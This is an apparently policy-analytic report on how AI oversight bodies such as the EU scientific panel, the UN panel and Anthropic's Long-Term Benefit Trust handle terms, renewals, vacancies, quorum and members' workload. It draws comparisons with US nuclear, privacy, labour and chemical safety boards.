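Pay should help most when candidates have the expertise but cannot spare the time, though there is little evidence for this. England's ethics committees rely on volunteers and are short of clinicians, but this may be less because the work is unpaid than because hospitals will not release doctors for an afternoon. The *Annual Report 2024/25* of Scotland's Ethical Standards Commissioner mentions a new review of pay and time commitment in Scottish public posts, which may provide better evidence. Pay carries some risk to independence, since a member who depends on the fee has a reason to please whoever decides on her renewal. Paying her employer for her time would reduce that risk, provided the employer does not also take money from developers.

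Training increases the number of qualified people. In 2022-23, 14 experienced members of England's ethics committees worked as mentors, training and supporting new members, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*. The following year the authority started a course for possible future chairs, and 14 members attended the first two sessions. The authority has not shown that either scheme kept people on the committees longer, and 14 is a small share of nearly 900 members. Still, a board that expects to need new chairs in five years has to start preparing them now.

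An AI review board could train promising candidates by letting them attend meetings without a vote. A statistician from medicine or an engineer from nuclear safety already knows how to question evidence, and could learn how developers test models. While they were learning, the board would depend more on its few experienced members. A developer that trained new members would also be teaching them which tests to trust, so it would matter who did the training.

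Widening the criteria fills seats faster than training more people does. The EU call accepted experience equivalent to a PhD, so people who had learned to test models outside universities could qualify. Zenner wanted the Commission to go further and recruit people in their twenties and thirties who work on advanced AI every day. He credits much of the success of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to vice-chairs who had hands-on experience and worked long hours. Younger experts may well have more time and more recent knowledge, so choosing them need not reduce the board's expertise. But they could lose more by offending a future employer, and companies may listen to them less.

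Widening the criteria to include other subjects is riskier. Zenner says that earlier European expert groups had too many AI generalists, who were close to policy debates but far from the technology. An authority that accepts people from neighbouring fields should reserve some seats for the skills hardest to find, as the ethics committees try to do with their experts, and say publicly when it can't fill them. Otherwise the board may look fully staffed when none of its members can assess a developer's tests.

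A smaller board needs fewer candidates and can spend more on each member. The main drawback is in expertise, because each member has to cover more subjects. Each recusal also weakens the board more. On the EU panel, the national minimums would become more restrictive too, since they take up half of the present 60 seats but would take up three-quarters of a panel of 40. The regulation sets no minimum size, so the Commission could choose a smaller panel next time, but it must state the number of seats in the call, before it knows how many people will apply.

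## Length of terms, renewal and staggering

Term length matters more when there are fewer qualified candidates. If members serve a single term of T years and the terms are staggered, a board of n seats needs n/T new members a year. A board of 12 needs six new members a year with two-year terms, but only three with four-year terms. Longer terms also give members time to get to know a developer. But a bad appointee stays on the board longer, and members may grow too comfortable with the people they oversee.

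The table compares the three main AI bodies with the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has reviewed nuclear reactors since the 1950s. The last column shows how many renewals a member would need to stay for 12 years, if the rules allowed it.

| Body | Seats | Term | Terms ending per year, on average | Renewals needed to serve 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | 5 | 1 year | 5 | 11 |
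| EU panel | 60 | 2 years | 30 | 5 |
| UN panel | 40 | 3 years | 13.3 | 3 |
| Reactor safeguards committee | 10 (August 2025) | 4 years | 2.5 | 2 |

The averages are misleading for the EU and UN panels because all the terms on each panel end on the same day. The European Commission may have almost no seats to fill for two years and then have to fill 60 all at once.

### Yearly votes at Anthropic's trust

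Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms. The lawyers who drafted the trust explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that these terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. Trustees can stay much longer than a year. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 Anthropic post that named the founding trustees, listed Neil Buddy Shah as chair, and The Standard still described him as chair in October 2026, so his colleagues must have renewed him about three times.

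When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic announced that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had "concluded their terms". That wording could describe either a trustee who wanted to leave or one whose colleagues did not want her back. A one-year term lets a board drop an ineffective member without accusing her of anything, but it also lets the board quickly drop a member who asks awkward questions. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive on appointments. If that duty covers reappointments, managers can comment on each of their overseers every year.

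### Renewal on the EU panel

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can renew an expert's two-year term any number of times. The chair and vice-chair can renew their terms in those posts only once, for a total of four years.

If the Commission renews 60% of the members when the first terms end in 2028, 36 experts will stay and 24 newcomers will arrive at once. If it keeps renewing at that rate, an expert will serve 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 terms on average, or five years. After four renewals, about eight of the original 60 would still be on the panel, starting their ninth year. Lengths of service would probably vary more than this, because the Commission is more likely to renew someone it has renewed before.

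A limit on the number of terms would shorten the average time members serve and increase the number of newcomers. The next table gives the long-run figures for 60 seats and the same 60% renewal rate.

| Limit | Average service | Newcomers every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One term | 2 years | 60 |
| Two terms | 3.2 years | 37 or 38 |
| Three terms | 3.9 years | 30 or 31 |
| No limit | 5 years | 24 |

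A two-term limit would require finding over 50% more new members than having no limit. Small countries would have the most trouble finding them. If Cyprus had only one suitable expert, the limit would force her out after four years and leave nobody to replace her.

Under the current rules, the panel members' terms will keep ending together, because anyone who replaces a member mid-term serves only the rest of that term. An expert who joins in the eighteenth month has six months left. The Commission could stagger the panel by amending its regulation to set four-year terms, with half of them ending every two years. It would then hold competitions as often as it does now, but for 30 seats each time.

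Staggering would also make continuity less dependent on the Commission. Under the present rules, experienced members remain only if the Commission renews them. With four-year staggered terms, 30 members would stay through every changeover, whatever the Commission thought of their work.

A single end date has advantages. The Commission sets the size of the panel for each term based on the expected workload and the expertise it needs, so in 2028 it could redesign the whole panel around new risks. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, also appoints its experts in large groups. In July 2024 it welcomed 180 of them for five-year terms (Food Safety Magazine, *EFSA Appoints 180 New Experts to Scientific Panels for 5-Year Term*, 2024) and divided the work of one panel between two new ones. EFSA attracted 40% more candidates than in 2017. A single large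 competition may get more attention than several small ones, although this comparison alone can't show that.

### The UN panel's single end date

All 40 terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029. Staggering them would mean dividing the members into groups of 13, 13 and 14, with one group's terms ending each year. The General Assembly could draw lots for first terms of one, two or three years, much as the first US senators did in 1789. Everyone appointed after that would serve the full three years.

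If nobody is renewed, members' experience averages a year and a half over time in both versions. With a single end date, the board's average climbs from zero to three years and then falls back to zero, while with staggered terms it stays between one and two years.

The fall to zero would come at a bad time because the panel reports every year. The first members presented their report 144 days after their appointment. If another is due in July 2029, an entirely new panel would have about the same amount of time to write it.

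Staggering would mean more politics and paperwork for the UN. If each selection took 140 days, as the last one did, the process would take up 38% of every year. The Assembly would also have to vote on members every year, giving any government that dislikes the panel a regular occasion to attack it. But a hostile group of states could replace only 13 or 14 members at a time, so it would need two rounds to replace a majority.

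The Standard points out that American companies once staggered their directors' terms for the same purpose, to discourage hostile takeovers. It adds that most large companies now elect every director annually, which makes them respond faster to shareholders. Anthropic plans to adopt staggered terms once most of its founders have left. Staggered terms slow any attempt to change a board, whether the aim is to capture it or to repair it.

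### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is independent of the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and advises the commission. It is a useful model for a long development programme because the same committee has examined successive reactor designs for almost seventy years. It can have up to 15 members, according to Nuclear News' *NRC appoints new members to ACRS* (2024).

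The NRC's *Bylaws* (2026) for the committee set out how the NRC appoints and reappoints members. The law fixes the term at four years and does not limit the number of terms. In practice, according to the NRC's *ACRS Membership*, members "normally serve no more than three terms", or 12 years. Because this limit is a custom, the NRC can exceed it to keep a specialist it cannot replace. It can also decline to renew someone after four years. The factors the bylaws list for reappointment are the expertise the committee needs, the member's contribution and professionalism, and whether she wants to continue.

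The NRC recruits publicly. In 2026 it sought candidates for one vacancy and accepted résumés until 30 July, according to *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*. Despite that title, the law provides for members to be paid. Candidates had to be US citizens and might have to sell securities or give up certain contracts and grants. The sitting members also recommend candidates, considering their availability, possible conflicts of interest and the balance of expertise for "the tasks that lie ahead". Members therefore help to choose their successors, as at Anthropic's trust, but here the NRC, a public authority, makes the appointment.

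The committee's terms end on different dates without any formal division into groups, because the NRC gives each new member a full four-year term. In August 2024 it appointed Craig Harrington and Scott Palmtag and reappointed two other members. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that Annie Kammerer was joining for four years. Four of the roughly ten terms may end in August 2028, but the terms cannot all end on the same day.

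If all ten members stayed for 12 years, the NRC would need a new member about every 14 months. It brought in three in the 17 months between August 2024 and January 2026. That suggests many members leave well before 12 years, though 17 months is too short to establish a rate.

Members pass on knowledge partly through the way they choose their leaders. They elect a chair, a vice-chair and a member-at-large each year, and nobody can chair for more than two years running. In August 2025 Greg Halnon was vice-chair and David Petti was member-at-large. By January 2026 Halnon was chair, Petti was vice-chair and Harrington was member-at-large. Promotion is not automatic, because members vote by secret ballot, but in this case the new chair and vice-chair had both already served as officers. The chair also reviews the work of the subcommittees early each year and is supposed to consult the previous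 chair.

Most of the detailed work happens in these subcommittees, where a newcomer can study a design alongside people who reviewed an earlier one. The bylaws call for the whole subcommittee to prepare a draft report instead of leaving it to one specialist, so more than one person should understand the reasoning. A member who disagrees with the final report can attach written comments, and colleagues can sign them. Someone who joins ten years later can read what the committee decided and what its members disagreed about. An AI board that treated its conditions on one model as a precedent for the next would benefit from the same practice.

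Permanent staff also provide continuity. They support the technical work and, according to the NRC, handle the paperwork for new appointments. The committee also keeps a list of outside consultants. Retired members have sometimes returned in that role, which lets the committee draw on their knowledge without reappointing them.

Long terms have not protected the committee's remit. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on what is "truly novel or noteworthy". Under the new bylaws, the committee concentrates on proposed reactors and safety standards, and takes up other work, such as the hazards of existing plants, when the NRC directs it to. A fixed term gives members some security, but they may have much less to review.

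### Leverage and familiarity

Courts offer some evidence that people who hope for renewal try to please whoever decides on it. In *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting*, Shepherd (2009) found that judges on the highest courts of American states tended to vote in line with the politics of the governors, legislators or voters who would decide whether to retain them. She did not find this pattern among judges with permanent posts or among those in their last term before mandatory retirement.

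Unlike judges, most safety board members work part-time, have careers elsewhere and may not care much about another term. The prospect of renewal should therefore influence a Harvard professor less than a judge whose salary is at stake. It should have the most influence where members value the seat highly, face frequent decisions and know that one body controls all the renewals. On those grounds, renewal is a greater concern for the EU panel than for the reactor safeguards committee, though each advises part of the institution that renews its members.

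*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on a related problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an honest auditor risked losing the client. For a random group of plants, the state regulator, working with the researchers, instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard. The design is strong, and the result supports taking both reappointment and pay away from the overseen company. But because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show how much changing reappointment alone would achieve.

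Studies of company directors deal with the opposite danger, that members stay too long. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that the value of American companies rose with the average tenure of their outside directors up to roughly nine or ten years and then declined. Companies with better prospects may keep their directors longer, so Huang and Hilary also looked at what happened when directors died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best-performing level and fall when it moved the average further away. They conclude that directors learn on the job for years before the drawbacks of familiarity outweigh the benefits of that learning.

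Research on auditors is less consistent. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found that companies' accounts were of lower quality when an audit firm had served them for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, with no decline after nine years or more. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that individual partners who had audited an Australian company for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. The results may differ because a firm can replace the people on an audit while keeping the client. The study of partners is the better comparison for a safety board, where the same individuals get to know the same managers.

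None of these studies measured safety, and a director who makes a company more valuable is not necessarily good at delaying its products. But the studies suggest that the first few years of service are often the weakest, and an expert on the EU panel who is not renewed leaves after two years. Many of the panel's experts have studied advanced models for years, however, so they should need less time to become useful than an auditor, who starts with no knowledge of the client's accounts.

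Familiarity can also begin long before an appointment, and term limits do not prevent that. Matthew Sunseri ran a nuclear operating company before joining the reactor safeguards committee, and Harrington spent 23 years at a nuclear plant.

A single long term would remove the leverage that renewal creates, since no member would have to worry about being asked back, and it would still prevent members from staying forever. If the EU panel had staggered six-year terms with no renewal, the Commission would need ten new members a year, compared with an average of 12 under two-year terms with 60% renewal. The longer term would therefore not require more candidates, provided most members served it in full. However, fewer people may be willing to commit for six years, and the Commission would be stuck for longer with a member who did little work, unless it could dismiss her.

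### Terms against the pace of AI

A six-year term seems long given how fast AI is developing. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year term, so if models could do one-hour tasks when a member joined, they could do 64-hour tasks when she left. Over the UN panel's three-year term, it would double nine times, a 512-fold increase.

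These figures assume that a recent trend will continue, and it may not. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the increase over two years would be eightfold. Checking a model that handles tasks 64 times as long also doesn't require 64 times as much expertise. Still, by the end of their terms, members will probably be overseeing systems very different from those they were chosen to judge.

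The delay in selection adds to the problem. By Anthropic's figure, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled twice between the EU panel's application deadline and the appointments. By the time the members' terms end in 2028, it will have doubled about eight times since they applied.

Shorter terms would not solve this well. Even a one-year term spans three doublings, and a board that replaced everyone yearly would spend much of its time recruiting and explaining its past decisions to new members. The people with the most current knowledge might also be the least willing to apply for such a short post.

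Some kinds of knowledge also go out of date faster than others. Knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses, or of the best test for a dangerous capability, may be obsolete within months. The ability to spot a badly designed experiment lasts much longer, and knowledge of what a developer promised three years ago can become more valuable with time. Many of the EU panel's experts work on AI every day, so their technical knowledge keeps growing after their appointment. A trustee whose main job is in health or foreign policy must work harder to keep up.

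Staggered terms help a board keep up in the fields where knowledge dates fastest. In the last month of the UN panel's present term, every member from the original selection will have served for almost three years. On a staggered panel, a third of the members would have joined within the past year. The appointing authority could choose each new group for its expertise in recently emerged problems, while the remaining members would have experience of earlier ones. However, only a third of the seats would change each year, and if a new risk appeared just after a round of appointments, the board would have to wait up to a year for the next.

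Temporary experts can fill that gap. When the reactor safeguards committee lacks expertise in a discipline, it brings in consultants on contract, who follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as members. An AI board could likewise bring in a specialist to review a single model, and keep its permanent seats for people who will stay to review later ones. The board itself would need to control who is chosen. Even the reactor safeguards committee lacks full control, because its executive director, an NRC employee, must approve every consultant.

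## Vacant seats and loss of quorum

Consultants can add expertise to a board, but they cannot vote, so they do not help it reach quorum when members leave. The board then needs new members, and finding them often takes months. Anthropic's trust had at least one empty seat for about 36 of its first 39 months. There is no public sign that it ever missed a decision for lack of members, but it often had only as many as it needed to make decisions.

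### From departure to replacement

The notice an appointing authority gets depends on why a member leaves. A fixed term ends on a known date, so the authority can have a successor ready. A resignation may come with a few weeks' notice, and a death with none. A board can ask members to give three months' notice, but it can do little about someone who leaves sooner, and it should not want to keep a member who has just accepted a job with the developer.

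A holdover rule avoids a vacancy by keeping the old member in the seat until a successor is appointed. This works when the member's term has expired and the member is willing to stay. But it also lets the appointing authority put off a difficult choice, and a holdover member who can be replaced on any day has less security than one with two years left to serve.

An acting member holds the powers of a seat temporarily, without going through the full appointment procedure. The appointing authority can fill the seat quickly because it skips some steps, which may include the checks on independence. An authority that wanted to avoid open competition could run a board on acting members for years. American federal law allows acting officials in many senior posts, but not in seats on independent boards whose members need the Senate's approval.

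Meanwhile the authority looks for a permanent member, with or without a reserve list, and vets the candidates. At Anthropic's trust, candidates may also meet the managers they would oversee. When Richard Fontaine joined, he said in a statement Anthropic published that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had made clear that the company took the challenges seriously. Candidates should learn about the company before accepting, but such meetings also give the managers an early chance to judge the candidate.

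A replacement either starts a full term or serves the rest of the predecessor's. Serving the rest of the old term keeps the original end dates but makes late vacancies hard to fill. Few people would go through vetting to join the EU panel for the last four months of a term, and the Commission would probably leave the seat empty.

The last step in filling a vacant seat is induction. A new member counts towards the quorum from the first day but may not yet know what the developer promised about its previous model. If learning this takes three months and members serve three years, they spend a twelfth of their service catching up, and vacancy statistics don't include this time.

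Some boards prepare for the loss of a quorum by delegating powers in advance to a committee, the chair or the staff. Delegation is safest for routine work. In December 2007 the US National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, had four members and was about to lose two. It delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom then left. The remaining two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months. In 2010 the Supreme Court held, in *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, that two members had no authority to act for the board, which put all those decisions in doubt.

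### What the AI boards' rules provide

In the table, "none known" means that no published rule on the point has come to light.

| | EU panel | UN panel | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdover | None known | None known | Not in the public summaries |
| Acting members | None known | None known | Not in the public summaries |
| Reserve list | Yes, for the panel's term | None known | Not in the public summaries |
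| Term of a replacement | The rest of the panel's term | None known | One year for trustees generally |
| Votes or quorum | Majority of the panel for a formal warning | Left to the panel's own working methods | Not in the public summaries |
| Delegation without a quorum | None known | None known | Not in the public summaries |

The EU panel is the best prepared for a single vacancy, because the Commission can fill it from its reserve list. It looks less prepared for the end of the term. Without a holdover rule, a late selection in 2028 would leave the AI Office with no panel unless the Commission had renewed some members. The UN panel faces the same problem in February 2029. A UN member who left before then would be harder to replace, since the Secretary-General would presumably have to recommend a successor and the General Assembly would have to vote, but the panel has 40 members and could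 manage without one.

Rules on vacancies and a quorum for Anthropic's trust would normally be in the trust agreement, which became public only in late October 2026. The public summaries cover neither, and the lawyers who drafted the trust mention no quorum or deadline for filling a seat. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to work for the company, Anthropic said only that the trustees would choose a successor under their "normal process".

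Meta's Oversight Board has been more open about its own trust and has published the full agreement, which has a section on the appointment, resignation, disability and removal of trustees (Oversight Board, 2026).

The most important rule for a self-perpetuating board is one that lets the remaining members fill empty seats without a quorum. Without it, a board of five that falls to two may be unable to decide anything, including who should join it. Under Delaware company law, the directors still in office can fill a vacancy even when they are too few for a quorum, and a single remaining director can do it alone, unless the company's own rules differ. Anthropic's trust is a Delaware trust, not a company, so it would need its own rule to the same effect. A court can usually appoint a trustee as a last resort, but a judge would then be choosing who oversees an AI developer.

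Besides its five voting trustees, the trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, this trustee has narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law. It could presumably keep the trust in existence if all five voting seats were empty, but nothing in the Forum's description suggests that it could elect directors.

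### What the trust could not do without a quorum

Losing a quorum would affect each of the trust's powers differently. If the trustees could not elect directors, the sitting directors would normally stay, because under Delaware law a director remains in office until a successor takes office. The trustees would then be unable to replace a director they had lost confidence in. Certain risk reports need the trust's approval, so they would be held up until it could vote again, unless the company changed its policy.

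The trustees also receive advance notice of some company decisions. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example and presumes that the notice is meant to let the trustees act through their directors. The notice is of little use if the trustees cannot meet in time to act on it.

An empty seat on Anthropic's board of directors has already weakened the trust's position. Jay Kreps, whom the trustees had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant when loops described the board on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trust's directors could therefore lose a vote that they would have won with a full board. Management had little reason to hurry the trustees to fill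 the seat, though nothing suggests that the trustees left it empty to give management this advantage.

### The five seats since 2023

The table covers the trust's seats from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic announced the first trustees, to mid-December 2026. If only the month of a departure is known, the table uses the middle of that month.

| Seat | Trustee | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving | Seat then empty for |
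|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neil Buddy Shah | September 2023 | Still serving | – | – |
| 2 | Jason Matheny | September 2023 | December 2023 | To prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work | 18 months |
| 2 | Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Still serving | – | – |
| 3 | Paul Christiano | September 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute | 21 months |
| 3 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | To join Anthropic | 4 months so far |
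| 4 | Kanika Bahl | September 2023 | By 21 January 2026 | Term concluded | 6 months |
| 4 | Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | Still serving | – | – |
| 5 | Zach Robinson | September 2023 | By 21 January 2026 | Term concluded | 9 months |
| 5 | Christopher Stubbs | 21 October 2026 | Still serving | – | – |

Anthropic has not said publicly which former trustee each new one replaced. According to Kahn, Cuéllar's departure left the seat that was still vacant after Stubbs joined. The other pairings assume that the trustees filled the oldest vacancy first. Different pairings would change the length of individual gaps but not their total.

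Stubbs brought the number of trustees to four. In November, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported, citing the revised prospectus, that the trust is meant to have five, but no fifth trustee appears to have been announced.

The trust's five seats were vacant for a combined 58 of 195 seat-months over 39 months, a vacancy rate of about 30%. The main uncertainty is when Bahl and Robinson left. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that their terms had ended but didn't give a date. If their last one-year terms ended on the trust's anniversary the previous September, the vacancy rate would be about 34%, and the trust would have had only two members, Shah and Fontaine, for about four months. Uncertainty about the exact days the others left changes the rate by less than a percentage point.

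Going by the announced dates, the trust never had fewer than three trustees, but it had exactly three for about 21 of its 39 months. If its quorum is three, a single illness or recusal could have stopped it from acting at any point in those 21 months. The longest such period, with two of the trust's seats empty, ran from April 2024 to June 2025. The trust was due to gain a majority of the board during that time. TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust's share of the five board seats would grow from one to two that July and to three in November.

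Anthropic could not easily have foreseen Matheny's departure after three months, and the remaining trustees had good reason to take time replacing him. But eighteen months is a long time to find one person, given that Anthropic's board had found the first five in about a year. The gaps in 2026 were shorter, at six and nine months, but Bahl and Robinson had left at the end of fixed terms, the kind of departure that gives the most warning.

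### How often a board can act

The long-run vacancy rate depends on two averages: how long members serve (S) and how long it takes to fill a seat after they leave (F). Each seat goes through a cycle of S months occupied and F months empty, so the vacancy rate is

v = F / (S + F).

If members serve 36 months on average and a replacement takes six, each seat is vacant for an average of 6 out of every 42 months, or about 14% of the time. Filling seats in three months would cut this to 3 out of 39, or about 8%. Doubling average service to six years would have the same effect, because the vacancy rate depends only on the ratio of replacement time to service time. For most boards, speeding up replacement is easier because nobody has to serve longer. A reserve list is one way to do this.

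The trust's record allows a rough estimate of both averages. Its trustees served a combined 137 months and five left, or one departure for every 27 months of service. The four vacancies that the trustees have filled lasted 13.5 months on average. The formula then gives a long-run vacancy rate of 33%, a little higher than the actual rate because the trust started with every seat full. If trustees left at the same rate but each search took six months, the vacancy rate would be about 18%. Five departures and four replacements are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that slow replacement has contributed more to the vacancy rate than early resignations have.

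The next step is to work out how often enough members would be in office. Suppose that a board has five seats and a quorum of three, and that each seat is empty independently of the others. If p = 1 − v is the chance that a seat is filled, the chance of having at least three members is

p⁵ + 5p⁴v + 10p³v².

The three terms are the chances of having exactly five, four and three members. The last column of the table also allows for recusals, again assuming a one-in-five chance that a member has a conflict on a given matter.

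| Vacancy rate | At least three members in office | Exactly three in office | At least three able to take part in a given decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 98% | 13% | 82% |
| 30% | 84% | 31% | 61% |

At the trust's vacancy rate, a board like this would have too few members about one-sixth of the time and would be unable to take almost 40% of its decisions. The trust itself did better at keeping enough members, since it always had at least three according to the announced dates. One explanation is that trustees do not leave independently. Anthropic announced Cuéllar's arrival and the two departures on the same day, and Bahl or Robinson may have stayed until he was ready to keep the number from falling below three. That would be an informal holdover, which depends on the goodwill of the person leaving.

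More often, linked departures make things worse. Terms may end together, one politician may dismiss several members, or a quarrel with the developer may lead colleagues to resign in protest. In the extreme case, all five members leave together every three years and the appointing authority takes six months to replace them. Each seat is still empty 14% of the time, but the board now lacks a quorum 14% of the time, compared with about 2% when vacancies are independent, and it has no members for six months in a row.

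Seats can also take longer to fill when several are vacant at once. A self-perpetuating board has fewer people to run the search when it needs more new members, and strong candidates may hesitate to join a board that others have just left. F then rises with the number of empty seats, although the formula uses a constant F.

A larger board is better protected against ordinary turnover. With a vacancy rate of 14%, the EU panel would still have about 51 experts, and chance alone would be very unlikely to bring it below 31. If the majority needed for a formal warning is based only on serving members, it would fall from 31 votes to 26. An empty seat would then be less of an obstacle to a warning than a recused member who still counts toward the total.

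Lowering the quorum also reduces the risk of losing it. With a quorum of two, a five-seat board with 30% of its seats empty on average would have enough members 97% of the time. But two people could then act for the whole board, and if both came from the same company or movement, the board would lose much of the variety that justified having five seats.

### Three American boards that ran short of members

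American federal boards have had more vacancies, and longer ones, than any AI review board, because AI review boards are newer. The president nominates members of the three boards below and the Senate confirms them, so a delay by either can keep a seat empty.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether the US government's counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. It is a close parallel to an AI review board because its five members examine secret work by powerful agencies and mostly give advice. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board lost its quorum of three.

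Two of those dismissed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February. In May a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled that their removal was unlawful and that they could return. On 1 July an appeals court suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. Litigation may eventually settle who was entitled to a seat, but it is a poor way to keep a board working. The two men sued within a month of their dismissal and won their first ruling within four, yet the board still could not rely on having a quorum.

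The board could no longer open new reviews, so it could not formally review any programme that began after the dismissals. It also could not issue reports or recommendations in its own name. Its staff could continue existing projects, and Williams could give advice as an individual. In May 2025 the board published a useful staff report on facial recognition at airports, but a staff report has less authority than one adopted by members of both parties. The European Commission had also relied on the board, citing its oversight in 2023 when it approved transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States.

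Like dismissals, unfilled vacancies can disable this board. It also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018, after members left and no replacements arrived. During those months, an agency under review could simply wait, without needing to attack the board.

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have been dismissed or disciplined. It has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. It lost its quorum in January 2017, when its chair resigned and left Mark Robbins as the only member. His term ended in 2018, and a holdover rule let him stay for one more year. He studied cases and recorded his votes, hoping that a second member would arrive and vote on them too. None did, and his votes lapsed when he left at the end of February 2019. The board then had no members until March 2022.

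The board's administrative judges kept hearing cases while it lacked a quorum. If neither side asked the board to review a judge's decision, the decision became final and the employee could take the matter to a federal court. If either side did ask, the case stopped until the board regained its quorum. By then, 3,793 cases were waiting, and the board needed most of the next three years to clear them.

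In June 2017 Congress kept one part of the work going by passing a law that let a single remaining member extend temporary orders protecting employees from suspected illegal treatment, such as retaliation against whistleblowers. This was a sensible delegation, since the power was narrow and urgent and the orders were temporary. But it still required one member, so no one could use the power after Robbins left.

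An AI board with a similar structure could let its staff keep testing models and collecting documents while it lacked a quorum. That would preserve much of its knowledge, but delay would do more harm than it does in employment cases, where an employee who wins after five years can still receive back pay. A board that first considers a dangerous model two years after its release can do little about harm it has already caused.

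The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents and recommends how to prevent them. It has five seats, and its quorum is normally three. Unusually, when fewer than three members are in office, the quorum drops to the number who remain. Katherine Lemos was the only member from May 2020 until early 2022, so she could legally act as the whole board.

The board kept sending investigators to accidents and approving reports. In 2021 it published its findings on a fatal gas release in Texas and on an explosion that killed four people at a silicone plant in Illinois. But investigations piled up, and the board did not clear the backlog until the end of 2023, after new members had joined. It was also short of investigators, so the empty seats explain only part of the delay.

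A quorum that shrinks as members leave suited the Chemical Safety Board fairly well because the board gives advice, and even a report approved by one person can help prevent another explosion. The same arrangement would be much riskier for a board whose approval a developer needs, since one remaining member could clear a model with no colleague to challenge her reasoning. Such a board could let any remaining member issue a warning or order a temporary delay, but still require three members to approve a release. The developer would then have a reason to want the empty seats filled quickly.

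## Pay, working time, staff and access to information

Board members need time for the work and access to information about what the developer is doing. AI boards publish much less about these conditions than about how they choose members. None appears to have disclosed how many hours its members work, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced how much it pays the people who oversee it.

### Working time

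In its call for applications, the European Commission told candidates for its scientific panel to expect regular meetings, preparatory work, and documents to read and comment on. It did not say how many days a year this would take, so a professor with a full teaching load had to guess. Companies also appoint people with demanding jobs. The Standard reported that one of the two directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee runs Novartis. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, heads a university department.

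The workload is also uneven. On 9 October 2026, 130 days after the European Commission appointed its members, the EU panel held a special meeting. According to the Commission, the meeting covered incidents of loss of control of models, recursive self-improvement, and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. The Commission has not published how much notice the members had or what work followed. Assuming each of the 60 experts spent two days preparing and one day attending, the meeting took 180 days of expert time, most of one person's working year. Any follow-up would fall mainly on the few members who specialise in these problems, and the AI Office probably wants the same people for its other urgent tasks.

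A simple formula gives the number of models a board can review in a year:

R = n(d − o) / h.

Here n is the number of members, d the days each one works in a year, o the days each one spends on meetings and training, and h the total days of members' time that one review takes. Suppose a board has five members who each work 30 days a year. Six meetings take two days each, including preparation, and training takes another four days, which leaves 14 days per member, or 70 in all. If three members spend five days each on a review, the board can complete four reviews a year. These figures are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

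| Change to the imaginary board | Days left for reviews | Complete reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 4 |
| One seat is empty | 56 | 3 |
| One special meeting takes three days from each member | 55 | 3 |
| The board has ten members | 140 | 9 |
| Each member works 60 days | 220 | 14 |
| Staff do the groundwork, so each reviewer needs two days | 70 | 11 |

A board like this one could just keep up with the four versions of Opus that Anthropic released in 2026, provided nobody left and nothing went wrong, and would have no time for the company's other models. (Anthropic's trustees do not review every model, so their own load is lighter.)

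Doubling the number of days each member works adds more capacity than doubling the number of members, because every new member has to spend time on meetings and training. This favours a small board of people who can give a lot of time, although such people are the hardest to recruit.

The EU panel has 60 members. If each took one task a year, and each task needed three experts, the panel could complete 20 tasks a year. Authorities in all 27 member states can ask for its help, so one request from each would exceed that capacity. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission's AI Office considers the panel's available capacity before accepting a national request. The office is therefore rationing time that it also wants for its own questions.

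### Pay and dependence

The European Commission pays panel members only when they lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested. Other members get their travel costs and, if the secretariat thinks it appropriate, a subsistence allowance. The regulation provides for "adequate" pay, but neither it nor the call gives a rate.

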